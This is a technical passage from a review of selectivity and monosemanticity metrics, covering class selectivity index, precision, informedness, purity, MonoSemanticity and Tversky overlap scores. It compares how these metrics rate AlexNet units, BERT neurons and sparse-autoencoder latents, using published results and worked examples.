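| C and D | D: S, class selectivity index, mutual information, d′ | C: all the others | C has the constant, and D responds to a second class |
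| C and E | E: S, kurtosis, class selectivity index | C: all the others | C has the constant, and E's images share no class |
| D and E | E: S, kurtosis | D: class selectivity index, mutual information, precision, informedness, d′ | E responds to fewer images, but to only one from each class |

A and C tie on the scores that don't change when a constant is added to a unit's activations, and A ranks higher on the rest. B and E tie on the scores that don't use labels, and B ranks equal to or above E on the rest.

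A researcher can remove some of these causes before scoring. Subtracting each unit's smallest activation makes C's scores equal to A's, except on d′. If classes 1 and 2 are two breeds of dog, merging them makes D a perfect detector of the merged class. No such step can determine whether A or B should rank higher. That depends on whether being silent for most of a class should raise a unit's score, as in a measure of concentration, or lower it, as in a measure of detection.

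Across the five units, the rank correlation between S and maximum informedness is −0.79. This does not measure how often the two scores disagree in practice, because the five units are extreme cases meant to make the scores differ.

### Fourteen units or 1,487

Gale and colleagues scored 233 of the 256 feature maps in AlexNet's last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 of the 4,096 units in its first fully connected layer (fc6), and 2,239 of the 4,096 units in its second (fc7). They scored only a random sample of units to save time. All the scores use the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly.

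In fc7, 1,487 units, two thirds of those scored, had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 on their 60 most activating images. Most of the layer therefore appears highly class-selective by the index, but almost none of it does by precision.

To see how the index and precision can differ so much, suppose a unit responded equally to 32 of the 1,000 classes and to nothing else. Its mean activation for its top class would be about 32 times the average for the other classes, so its index would be 0.94. But its 60 most activating images would come from all 32 classes, with about five from the most common one, so its precision would be only about 0.08.

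The high index values are unlikely to be due to chance. With about 720 photographs per class, a unit that responded with equal strength to a random 1 percent of the photographs would typically have an index of about 0.40. Most fc7 units must therefore respond to some classes much more than to others, but the index doesn't show how many classes those are.

*Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, the earlier comparison on the same photographs, gives averages for each layer. Its precision score uses the top 100 images, and its "top-class selectivity" is the same as recall at perfect precision.

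| Layer | Class selectivity index | Top-100 precision | Recall at perfect precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 0.49 | 0.10 | below 0.0025 |
| fc6 | 0.84 | 0.12 | below 0.0025 |
| fc7 | 0.85 | 0.15 | below 0.0025 |

All three scores rise from the convolutional layer to the fully connected ones, but they differ greatly in size. A recall of 0.0025 corresponds to fewer than two images from an average class.

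Layer averages do not show how closely the scores agree about individual units. Ranking units by informedness could put different units at the top than ranking them by the index. Each score also has its own best class for a unit, so two scores for the same unit may describe different classes.

Keeping only correctly classified photographs probably raises the class-based scores somewhat, because a photograph of a butterfly that hardly activates the units associated with butterflies is more likely to be misclassified and therefore excluded. Leavitt and Morcos object to measures that relate a unit's activity to the network's accuracy, naming top-class selectivity as an example. Such measures can't be used to test whether selectivity affects accuracy, because a change in accuracy alone would change the score.

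### A second class that scores as well as the first

To test whether a high index means a preference for a single class, the earlier comparison also computed the index for the class with the second-highest mean. It averaged 0.464 in conv5, 0.821 in fc6 and 0.831 in fc7, compared with 0.491, 0.844 and 0.848 for the top class. The fc7 averages correspond to a top class mean about 12 times the average of the other classes and a second class mean about 11 times that average. These ratios are rough because they are calculated from averages over units, but they suggest that a typical unit's mean for its second class is close to its mean for its first.

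Related classes, such as breeds of dog, probably explain some of this. Unit fc7.0 is harder to explain this way. Its index is 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, so its mean response to chainsaws is about 97 percent of its mean response to maypoles. Its precision is highest for orangutans, at 14 percent. The paper gives its top-class selectivity as 0.001 percent, but this is presumably a proportion of 0.001, because even one photograph is almost 0.1 percent of the largest class.

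*Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* suggests that these problems may help explain why Morcos and colleagues found little evidence that networks depend on their selective units. If the index gives high scores to units with no clear favourite class, removing those units is a poor test of whether class-selective units matter. However, Morcos and colleagues repeated all their experiments with mutual information instead and got qualitatively similar results. Mutual information has its own drawbacks, but it does not score a unit with two favourite classes as if it had one. The index's flaws can therefore explain only part of their finding.

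### The Monarch butterfly unit

Unit fc6.1199 has the highest precision in its layer, with Monarch butterflies in 59 of its top 60 images and 95 of its top 100. Its class selectivity index is 0.92 and its maximum informedness is 0.82. It counts as a Monarch detector under the precision cut-off of 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues used.

Gale and colleagues plotted the unit's response to all 1,241 Monarch photographs. The responses averaged 39.2 and ranged from 0 to 95, with Monarchs at every level in between. The most common response was 0, which 72 photographs (5.8 percent) produced even though a person would easily recognise the Monarchs in them. A threshold that admits only the top 60 images has a false-discovery share of 2 percent but misses 95 percent of the Monarchs.

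At the threshold with the highest informedness, Gale and colleagues report a false-alarm rate above 99 percent, which is again a false-discovery share. Because 72 Monarchs produce no response, recall can't exceed 0.94 at any threshold above zero, so an informedness of 0.82 implies a false-positive rate of at most about 0.12. That is at most about 88,000 of the 720,295 other photographs, compared with fewer than 1,200 Monarchs. The false-discovery share is therefore at most 98.7 percent, slightly below the reported figure.

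Nearly all of that 98.7 percent comes from the rarity of Monarchs. If half the photographs showed Monarchs, the same unit at the same threshold would have a false-discovery share of at most 12 percent. The lowest value for any unit, 0.96, has a similar explanation.

The choice of threshold makes the figure look even worse. Informedness gives equal weight to the share of Monarchs the unit misses and the share of other photographs it wrongly includes. Because there are 580 other photographs for every Monarch, the threshold that maximizes informedness is much too low for anyone who wants mostly Monarchs above it. The two thresholds for fc6.1199 are therefore near opposite extremes. Neither tests the looser standard that Gale and colleagues propose for a detector, which is more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at a single threshold. Recall at 50 percent precision would test it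 directly.

The units with the other record scores also responded to Monarchs. Unit fc7.255 had the highest recall at perfect precision of all the hidden units (0.08), with a precision of 0.97 and an index of 0.9, and another unit had the highest informedness (0.91). Monarchs' bright, regular wing pattern probably makes them an unusually easy class, so these three units are better seen as the best cases in the network than as typical ones.

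### Output units on the same scores

Gale and colleagues consider the 8 percent recall of fc7.255 too low for the term "object detector". The network's output layer, fc8, has one unit for each class, and training pushes each unit to respond to its own class. Yet *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* reports an average recall at perfect precision of only about 5 percent for these units. The goldfinch unit, one of the best, reached 8.4 percent. By this measure, the best hidden unit, fc7.255, is more selective than a typical output unit.

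AlexNet classified every photograph in the data correctly using these output units, so a unit can have a low score and still support correct classification. The network chooses the class whose unit responds most strongly to a given photograph, whereas recall at perfect precision compares one unit's responses across photographs. A picture of another yellow bird might give 20 on the goldfinch unit and 25 on the unit for its own species, while a dim picture of a goldfinch gives 15 on the goldfinch unit and less on all the others. The network classifies both correctly, but the goldfinch picture ranks below the other bird on the goldfinch unit.

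The softmax, the network's final step, converts the 1,000 outputs for each photograph into probabilities that add up to 1. After this step, the average recall at perfect precision rose to about 80 percent, and the goldfinch unit's score rose to 95.2 percent. Even then, few of the units were localist, though the paper gives the figure as 10 percent in one place and none in another. A few goldfinch photographs still had a lower goldfinch probability than some photographs of other things. The paper concludes that the localist measure is too strict and top-class selectivity too narrow, while precision and the index overestimate selectivity.

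The same comparison weakens any argument that hidden units are unselective because none is localist. A localist unit in AlexNet would have to separate one class from more than 700,000 other photographs without exception, while the recurrent networks in which Bowers and colleagues found localist units were tested on far fewer inputs. Gale and colleagues suggest that those networks learned localist units because they had to hold several words in memory at once, but allow that the difference in size could be responsible.

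### What people saw in the units

Gale and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgement. They used a version of activation maximisation, which searches for artificial pictures that strongly activate a unit, that keeps the pictures realistic and varied. They generated 100 pictures for each unit in conv5, fc6 and fc8, and asked 333 paid volunteers whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common, and if so, what it was. Each volunteer judged about 50 panels, and five or six people judged each panel.

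| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Name matches the class of the most activating photograph | Name matches the class with the highest index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 22% | 4.3% | 34% | 0% |
| fc6 | 21% | 3.1% | 23% | 19% |
| fc8 | 71% | 59% | 95% | 95% |

The last two columns cover only units for which at least 80 percent of the answers were "yes". People, the most activating photograph and the index almost always agreed in the output layer but rarely in the hidden layers. For unit conv5.183, everyone saw an object and the name was "dogs". The most activating photograph also showed a dog, a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor". A unit can respond more strongly to a few dogs than to any monitor and still have a higher mean for monitors, if it responds weakly to most dogs.

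The conv5 percentages are based on only 11 units (4.3 percent of 256), so the 34 percent is about four units and has a standard error of 14 points. The low share of "yes" answers also applies only to objects, because the instructions told volunteers to answer "no" when the pictures shared only a colour, a shape or a texture. A unit with a clear preference for stripes would count as uninterpretable. The experiment shows that few hidden units in these layers have an obvious preferred object, and that the index is a poor guide to the object when there is one.

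### Bus units in other networks

Gale and colleagues tested whether newer networks have better detectors, using units that Network Dissection had already labelled. They chose the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" in each of three networks, two trained to recognise Places-365 scenes and one trained to recognise ImageNet's object classes. They then measured each unit's responses to ImageNet photographs, which include school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses.

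| Network and training data | Mean response to buses | Mean response to everything else | Class selectivity index | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, Places-365 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16, Places-365 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

All three units respond more to buses than to other things, but none reaches a precision of 0.75. The first has a precision of 0, although no other unit in its network matched the outlines of buses better.

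Some of the apparent errors could be correct responses. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a photograph labelled "traffic light" with a bus in the background counts against a unit that responds to the bus. Network Dissection would count the same response as a hit, because its labels cover every pixel. Missing labels seem unlikely to explain a precision of 0, because all of the most activating photographs would need to contain an unlabelled bus. The unit more probably responds to something that buses share with other objects, such as rows of windows, and "bus" was the available label with the highest IoU.

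### Features that are not classes

Every class-based score compares a unit's responses with human-supplied labels, but a unit may respond reliably to something that has no label. Gale and colleagues allow for this when they describe fc6.1199 as responding to unknown features that occur more often in photographs of Monarchs than in others.

Suppose the feature is a pattern of orange and black that appears in 90 percent of Monarch photographs and 5 percent of all others. A unit that detected this pattern perfectly would have an informedness of 0.85 for Monarchs and a precision of about 3 percent, with some 36,000 false positives. The real Monarch units have similar numbers. A low score therefore shows that a unit is a poor detector of the class, but not that it is unselective.

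Someone could make this defence for any unit, because almost any set of images has some feature in common. To test it, a researcher has to state the feature in advance, label a new set of images for it and score the unit again. Network Dissection does part of this with its labels for colours, textures and parts.

There is also some causal evidence that selective units matter for their classes. Gale and colleagues cite an ablation study in which switching off the most selective units tended to harm the corresponding classes more than others. Leavitt and Morcos describe the same study but note that the harmed class was not always the one the unit was selective for, and that gains in other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged.

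Part of the disagreement is about the word "detector". Nobody disputes that fc6.1199 responds far more to Monarchs on average, or that it misses most of them at a high threshold. Whether it counts as a detector depends on whether the word means a unit whose strongest responses have a common theme or one that recognises most members of a class.

### Training a network to raise one score

Two scores that agree on ordinary networks can diverge when a training method optimises one of them. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective, weighted by α, for the average class selectivity index of a network's units. A positive α raises the index and a negative α lowers it. They computed top-K precision to check that the method affected selectivity in general and not just their own index. They set K to the number of test images per class, which was 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for Tiny ImageNet,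 a reduced version of ImageNet.

Lowering the index consistently lowered precision. Raising it consistently raised precision in ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, the two scores rose together consistently at small positive values of α but not at larger ones.

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that a unit can reach a high index by becoming very sparse, which does not raise its precision. A unit that responds to ten images of cats and to nothing else has an index of 1. Its precision is only 0.11, because the other 990 of its top 1,000 images are tied at zero, and about a tenth of those are cats by chance. Unit B's scores disagree for the same reason.

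The data fit this explanation. Leavitt and Morcos called a unit sparse if it was silent for at least half of the images. Positive regularisation made more ResNet20 units sparse, while in ResNet18 sparse units exceeded 10 percent only at α of 10 or more. Dead units may also have contributed. Their number grew roughly in proportion to α in ResNet20 but not in ResNet18. A dead unit has an index of 0 and, if ties are broken at random, a precision of about 0.1 on ten classes, so more dead units lower the average index towards 0 and the average precision towards about 0.1.

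Sparseness doesn't fully explain why these networks lost accuracy. At an α of 0.7, most units in ResNet20 still responded to more than 80 percent of the images, but accuracy had already dropped by 5 percent. The two scores therefore disagree mainly under strong regularisation, after accuracy has clearly fallen.

### Four ways to find face units

Neuroscientists look for face-selective areas of the brain with several different tests, and researchers have applied the same tests to artificial networks. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four of them on a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. They used a standard set of pictures from brain-imaging studies that includes faces and several other categories, and scored five layers. The tests were:

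- the face selectivity index, which requires a value above 0.3, or roughly twice as strong a response to faces as to other pictures
- d′ above 0.65
- a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the order of the responses, at p < 0.001
- t-tests against each other category separately, all of which the unit must pass at p < 0.05 after a correction for multiple testing

Among individual units, each tied to one position in the image, the face selectivity index selected up to 20 percent, and the other tests selected 3 percent at most. When the values in each feature map were combined into one number per picture, d′ selected the most, up to 35 percent of the maps. Averaging over the map always gave fewer selective maps than taking the maximum or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares.

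Variability probably explains much of this. The face selectivity index uses only the two means, while d′ divides their difference by the spread of the responses. Suppose a unit's mean response is 2 for faces and 1 for other pictures, and its standard deviation equals its mean in both cases. Its index is 0.33, which passes, and its d′ is 0.63, which just fails. Averaging four such units that vary independently leaves the index at 0.33 but doubles d′ to 1.26. Neighbouring positions in a real feature map are not independent, so averaging them would still raise d′, but by less.

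The plain average selects fewer maps than the maximum does, perhaps because a face covers only some of the positions and the average includes the rest. Two studies could therefore report 20 percent and 3 percent face-selective units for the same network. The thresholds add to the difference, because an index of 0.3 is not necessarily as strict as a d′ of 0.65, and p-values depend on how many pictures the researcher shows.

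Lado and Dobs also compared each score's ranking of feature maps in the last convolutional layer with a ranking from lesioning, which removes parts of the network and measures the loss in performance. The face selectivity index agreed best with the lesion ranking, but the correlation was only −0.29 (the negative sign presumably reflects the direction of the ranks). The two rankings share about 8 percent of their variance, so even the best score is a poor guide to which maps the network needs for faces. The three other tests ranked the maps similarly to one another, but differently from both the index and the lesions.

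For each method, Lado and Dobs also trained a linear classifier to tell 100 people apart, using the activations of 96 feature maps chosen by that method and ten pictures per person. Accuracy was very similar for all four methods, which they interpret as a sign that the methods capture comparable information about the task. They may be right, but identity information could also be spread widely across the layer, in which case many sets of 96 maps would do equally well. Training classifiers on 96 randomly chosen maps would distinguish the two possibilities.

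From the seventh convolutional layer onward, the four scores also agreed more in a trained network than in the same kind of network with random weights, and agreement increased with depth only after training. This suggests that the scores agree better when units have strong preferences than when they have only weak, accidental ones. Lado and Dobs tested one category and one type of network, so the exact percentages may not hold for others.

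### Selectivity together with strength

The next layer multiplies a unit's activation by a weight, so a strong response affects it more than a weak one, whereas detection scores count all activations above a threshold equally. For fc6.1199, an index of 0.92 and a Monarch mean of 39.2 imply a mean of about 1.6 for all non-Monarch photographs, and about 9 for the ones that activate the unit at all. A typical false positive therefore contributes about a quarter as much to the next layer as a typical Monarch. This supports the assumption behind precision that the top activations matter most. But non-Monarch photographs are so numerous that they account for about 96 percent of the unit's total activation.

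In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested whether activation strength matters in AlexNet, VGG-16 and two newer image networks. For each class and layer, they measured every unit's average activation and its selectivity (its mean activation for the class minus its mean for other classes). They divided the units into a grid of 16 equal groups by these two measures, switched off one group at a time, and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

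Removing the group with the highest selectivity and the highest activation caused the largest drop in all four networks. In one AlexNet layer, it lowered the rank of "bookcase" by almost 300 places. Removing selective groups with weaker activations often had little effect. Linear classifiers trained on each group were most accurate on groups that responded much more, or much less, to the class than to others, but removing the groups that responded less had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class. Researchers can therefore sometimes decode information from a group of units that the network does not use, which may also be why Lado and Dobs found equal decoding alongside weak agreement with lesions.

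These results help explain why the class selectivity index alone predicts damage poorly. The index is a ratio, so a unit with class means of 0.01 and 0.001 gets the same score as one with means of 10 and 1. But some of the effect would be expected whatever the units respond to, because switching off the most active units removes the most signal. Activation strength is also an imperfect measure of influence, because a rectified unit's outgoing weights can cancel any change in the scale of its activations. Multiplying each activation by the size of the unit's outgoing weights would avoid this problem.

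## Scoring language-model neurons and sparse-autoencoder latents

Every photograph in ImageNet has one of 1,000 labels, but the words on a web page have none, and nobody has a complete list of the concepts a language model might represent. Kurtosis and firing density don't use concepts, so they still work for language models. But they also give units B and E the same score, although B's five images share a class and E's do not. A score needs information about concepts to separate the two units. Researchers can get it by annotating the inputs, asking a language model to describe what a unit responds to, or measuring how similar the activating inputs are to one another.

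### Top-activating examples

Researchers often start with the inputs that activate a unit most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be misleading. They recorded the final-layer activations of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, on 624,712 sentences from four collections. One contained questions from the website Quora, two contained sentences from Wikipedia, and one contained sentences from novels. For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in one of the Wikipedia sets began with dates, and those from the novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one collection would have found a convincing label for the neuron, but the label would have depended on the collection.

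Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set held a neuron's top sentences or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for 25 neurons, compared with 14 percent of the random draws. But both also found a pattern in 82 percent of the sets for 33 random directions, each a random mixture of all 768 neurons in the layer. A pattern in the top ten is therefore no evidence that a BERT neuron has a special role. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

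Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by noting that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of activation space, with its own extremes. They tested few neurons and accepted some patterns as loose as "quoted speech", but they applied the same standard to the random directions. Network Dissection did better on a similar check, since randomly rotating AlexNet's activations removed most of the detected concepts. That may be because it uses every pixel above a threshold instead of the top ten inputs, although the networks also differ.

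### Purity and other scores that use labels

Purity is a simple score for labelled inputs: the share of a latent's activating inputs that belong to its most common class. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) computed two versions of it in *Beyond the Hard Budget*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of three image networks, which are lists of numbers summarising each image. Each autoencoder had 8,192 latents and kept only the k largest activations per image. Binary purity counts every activating image equally, so it equals precision with an activation threshold of zero. Activation-weighted purity is the latent's total activation on the most common class divided by its total activation on all images.

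Both versions choose the most common class by counting images, so they can score a latent on a class that accounts for little of its activation. Suppose a latent's activation is 100 on each of ten pictures of bears and 1 on each of twenty pictures of dogs. Its most common class is dogs, so its binary purity is 20/30, or 0.67, and its weighted purity is 20/1,020, or 0.02, although bears account for 98 percent of its activation.

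Purity also depends heavily on firing density. For autoencoders trained on embeddings from one of the three networks, a ViT (vision transformer) that had learned from labelled images, average binary purity was 0.244 with k at 32, 0.127 with k at 64 and 0.065 with k at 128. This halving can be predicted by counting how many images each latent is active for. Jacquier and colleagues used ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes. With k at 32, the average latent is active for at most 50,000 × 32 / 8,192, or 195 images. Only 50 of those can share a class, so a latent active for 195 images cannot score above 0.256. The limits for the larger values of k are 0.128 and 0.064. Latents that are active less often can score higher, so these are not limits on the average, but the measured averages are close to them.

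This matters for the paper's main proposal, an extra training penalty on activations outside the top k. With k at 32, the penalty raised the ViT's average binary purity from 0.244 to 0.384. An average that high is possible only if some latents are active for far fewer than 195 images, so part of the gain may come from latents firing more rarely rather than matching the classes better. Comparing latents with the same firing density would separate the two effects.

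*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) describes two other scores that need labels. The Feature Monosemanticity Score measures how a concept classifier's performance changes when the researcher removes or adds latents. If performance drops sharply without one latent and adding others barely improves it, that latent probably carries most of the concept. However, if two latents carry the same concept, removing either one may barely change performance.

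The other score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. In its simplest form, it compares a unit's activations on inputs that contain the concept with its activations on all other inputs. It ranges from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions that never overlap. For class 1, units A and C score 1 bit, D scores 0.74 and B scores 0.03. Unlike purity, this score drops when a unit misses most of a class.

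### Two checks on the scores for descriptions

For language models, the concept is often a sentence that another model wrote after reading the inputs that activate the unit most. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that nearly every method for scoring how well the sentence fits compares the unit's activation on each input with a record of whether that input contains the concept. The record can come from labelled data, human raters, a model's judgement, or the prompts used to generate the inputs. The methods differ mainly in how they make the comparison, and the paper tests 18 ways.

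Two tests check whether a score falls, as a good score should, when a concept's labels are altered. The Missing Labels Test removes half of the labels at random, which simulates a description that is too specific. The Extra Labels Test labels random inputs until the concept has twice as many, which simulates a description that is too general. The second test also shows whether a score accounts for concept members the unit misses, because a unit that matched the original labels responds to only about half of the doubled set.

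The table shows the results of both tests for a unit that responds equally to every input containing a concept and to no other input. The concept appears in 0.1 percent of the inputs. All the scores start at 1. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Informedness | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
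| AUC | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Informedness and AUC hardly change when half the labels are removed, because the inputs that wrongly lose their labels are a tiny share of all the inputs counted as outside the concept. The class selectivity index hardly changes in either test. It has the same weakness as the mean activation difference, though only the latter is among the 18 scores.

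Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern in real units from image and language models. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 in over 90 percent of cases on both tests, for real units and for simulated ideal ones. The five scores that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Precision never fell when they added labels. Recall fell in only 46 percent of cases when they removed labels, and mean activation difference in 60 percent. They tested AUC both with the unit predicting the concept and with the concept predicting the unit, and each version failed one test. Their paper swaps the names "precision" and "recall" relative to this report, because they treat the unit's activity as the truth that the concept has to predict.

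A good score can also fail because of how researchers sample inputs. To save money, they often test a description on a mix of highly activating and random inputs. Correlation passed both tests on uniformly sampled inputs but failed the Extra Labels Test on 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent of activations plus 25 random ones. If a concept covers 0.2 percent of all inputs, doubling its labels adds a label to at least one of the 25 random inputs only about 5 percent of the time, so the score usually stays the same, almost as if the sample contained only top examples.

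The paper also tested the scores on units with a known concept, such as the output units of a classifier, and measured how well each score separated correct descriptions from incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. Precision reached 0.67, and correlation on the mixed sample reached 0.66. Cosine similarity is sensitive to a unit's average activation. For class 1, it is 1.0 for unit A and 0.34 for unit C, while correlation is 1.0 for both.

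Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that passing the two tests is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score. Uniform sampling can miss the few tokens that activate a rare latent. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a latent that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up only about 0.01 percent of tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens has a 99 percent chance of containing neither, and a description that mentions only Socrates would then look perfect.

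A researcher can avoid both problems by sampling active and inactive inputs separately and weighting each group by its true share, which the firing density gives. This works well for precision, but estimating recall still takes many labels because the concept examples a latent misses are all among the inactive inputs. If a latent misses a concept on one inactive token in 10,000, finding ten misses requires labelling about 100,000 inactive tokens.

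### Similarity under an outside encoder

The MonoSemanticity score avoids labels and descriptions. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, developed it for image networks. It takes four steps:

1. Pass every image through a separate, already trained network, the encoder, and compute the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ between the embeddings of each pair of images.
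2. Rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, which gives a weight wᵢ for each image.
3. Multiply the two images' weights to get a weight for each pair.
4. Average the similarities with these weights, leaving out pairs of an image with itself:

MS = Σ wᵢwⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢwⱼ

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. The paper reports scores as high as 1.00, which with this formula would require almost every image in the set to activate the unit fully and to have the same embedding. The researchers presumably computed the weighted average, which is the formula Jacquier and colleagues print.

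Suppose that two images of the same class have a similarity of 0.6 and two images of different classes have a similarity of 0.1. Units A and B score 0.6 because all their pairs come from class 1. C also scores 0.6 because the rescaling removes its constant 10. D scores 0.35 because it has 9,900 pairs within a class and 10,000 across its two classes. E scores 0.1. If D's two classes are breeds of dog with a similarity of 0.5 to each other, D's score rises to 0.55. This is an advantage over purity, which treats any two classes as equally different.

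*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) rewrites the sum as a quadratic form, which avoids computing over a billion pairs one by one for 50,000 images. If every embedding eᵢ has length 1, the numerator over ordered pairs is |Σ wᵢeᵢ|² − Σ wᵢ², and the denominator is (Σ wᵢ)² − Σ wᵢ². For a unit with many activating images, the score is therefore close to the squared length of their weighted average embedding. The paper also applies the score to image patches instead of whole images, because its autoencoders are trained on patches.

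Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement by showing people the 16 most activating images of each unit in 1,000 pairs and asking which set looked more focused on one thing. The majority of three answers matched the score in 79 percent of pairs. Agreement was 56 percent when the two scores were within 0.1 of each other and over 93 percent when they differed by 0.8 or more. This supports the score as a measure of how alike the top images look. The test can't show whether weaker activations fit the same concept, because people saw only the top images.

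The original neurons of the image-and-caption network CLIP all scored about 0.01 with DINOv2 as the encoder. In a sparse autoencoder with as many latents as CLIP's last layer has neurons, the average was 0.12 and the best latent scored 0.57. Some of this difference arises because latents are often exactly 0, rather than because they represent concepts better. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on the 50 images of one class and 0 on the other 49,950, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 6 separates the class perfectly. But the rescaling sets the lowest noise value to 0, so a typical image outside the class gets a weight of about 0.26. Pairs within the class then make up about 0.001 percent of the total weight, and the neuron scores the same as one that responds at random. A neuron that detects a class perfectly can therefore score low if its activation is never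 exactly 0, and the score suits latents much better than neurons.

The best latents in the widest autoencoders, which had 64 times as many latents as the layer had neurons, scored 1.00 in every layer tested. Most of these autoencoders had roughly 65,000 latents, with about 23 active per image, so the average latent was active for only about 18 of 50,000 images. A latent that is active for two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1, so these maximum scores may be weak evidence that the latents represent concepts.

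### The encoder sets the floor

The same CLIP neurons that scored about 0.01 under DINOv2 scored 0.48 when Pach and colleagues used a smaller CLIP model as the encoder. Filus and Pokuciński attribute such differences to anisotropy, the tendency of a network's embeddings to point in similar directions regardless of the image. Across their images, the mean cosine similarity between embeddings was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another network trained on images and text) and 0.07 for DINOv3 (trained on images alone). MonoSemanticity scores followed the same order, from highest with CLIP as the encoder to lowest with DINOv3.

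The formula predicts this order. A unit that responds to random images scores about the encoder's mean similarity, so that mean is the chance level, just as the shuffled-label average is for the class selectivity index. Subtracting the chance level b and dividing by 1 − b corrects for this. With the original neurons' score as b, the correction lowers the same-width autoencoder's average from 0.59 to 0.21 under CLIP and from 0.12 to 0.11 under DINOv2, which narrows the gap between the encoders from 0.47 to 0.10.

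The choice of encoder can reverse a comparison between networks. Jacquier and colleagues scored each autoencoder with the same network that supplied its training embeddings. With k at 32, the labelled-image ViT had the lowest average MonoSemanticity score, at 0.35, while CLIP scored 0.50 and SigLIP2, a similar network to CLIP, scored 0.59. But the ViT had the highest activation-weighted purity, at 0.42, while CLIP scored 0.29 and SigLIP2 scored 0.36. The two scores agreed better within each network, since the first training penalty raised both in all nine settings where the paper reports both. Comparisons that keep the encoder fixed are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between networks.

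The score also depends on which images the encoder embeds close together. A latent that responds to everything red, from strawberries to fire engines, has a single, easily named concept, but the embeddings of its images may differ widely. The score favours concepts that fill the whole image in a similar way each time.

### Overlap between sets of latents

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs neither labels nor an outside encoder. They base it on the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory that people judge two things as similar when they share many features and differ in few. The features here are the autoencoder's own latents. To score a latent, they

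1. count each latent as active on an image if its activation is above its average over the training images,
2. list the active latents for every image,
3. draw up to 1,000 pairs of images on which the latent being scored is active,
4. divide the number of latents active on both images by the number active on at least one, and average over the pairs.

Two images with 32 active latents each, 16 of them shared, have an overlap of 16/48, or 0.33. A latent for bird wings should be active on images that also activate latents for beaks and feathers, while a latent for several unrelated things should be active on images with few other active latents in common.

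This score has a chance level too, because any two images in the calculation share at least the latent being scored. The minimum overlap is 1/19, or 0.053, if an autoencoder allows ten active latents per image, and 1/127, or 0.008, if it allows 64. Filus and Pokuciński found higher scores for autoencoders that keep the ten largest activations per image than for those that keep more. Some of that difference must come from the minimum, which is not negligible when typical averages are small. One autoencoder with about 32 active latents per image averaged 0.084.

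They compared their score with the MonoSemanticity score on 18 autoencoders for each of the three networks, using each network as its own encoder. For DINOv3, the rank correlation across latents was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings. The correlation ranged from 0.62 to 0.82 for BLIP2 and from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. Anisotropy may explain the weaker agreement for CLIP, but a constant floor alone wouldn't change the ranking of latents within one network, so other properties of the embeddings must contribute.

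Even for DINOv3, the Tversky and MonoSemanticity scores ranked some pairs of latents in opposite orders. In one pair, the first latent's top images mixed islands with musical instruments, and the second's mixed animals, textures, boats and food. The first had the higher Tversky score (0.12 versus 0.05), but the second had the higher MonoSemanticity score, though both were near 0.3. Most people would probably agree with the Tversky ranking here. However, this evidence comes from a few latents chosen for display, and it again relies on top images.

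In a larger test, Filus and Pokuciński trained a linear classifier on each autoencoder's latents, set the latents with the largest weights for a class to zero, and measured how much accuracy on that class dropped. Autoencoders with higher average scores tended to show larger drops. When they removed one latent, the drop correlated more strongly with the Tversky score for CLIP (0.78, versus 0.72 for the MonoSemanticity score), but more strongly with the MonoSemanticity score for DINOv3 (0.88 versus 0.84) and BLIP2 (0.82 versus 0.72). With 18 autoencoders per network, differences of this size could easily be chance. The correlations may also come from the number of active latents, because autoencoders with fewer active latents tended to have both higher scores and larger drops.

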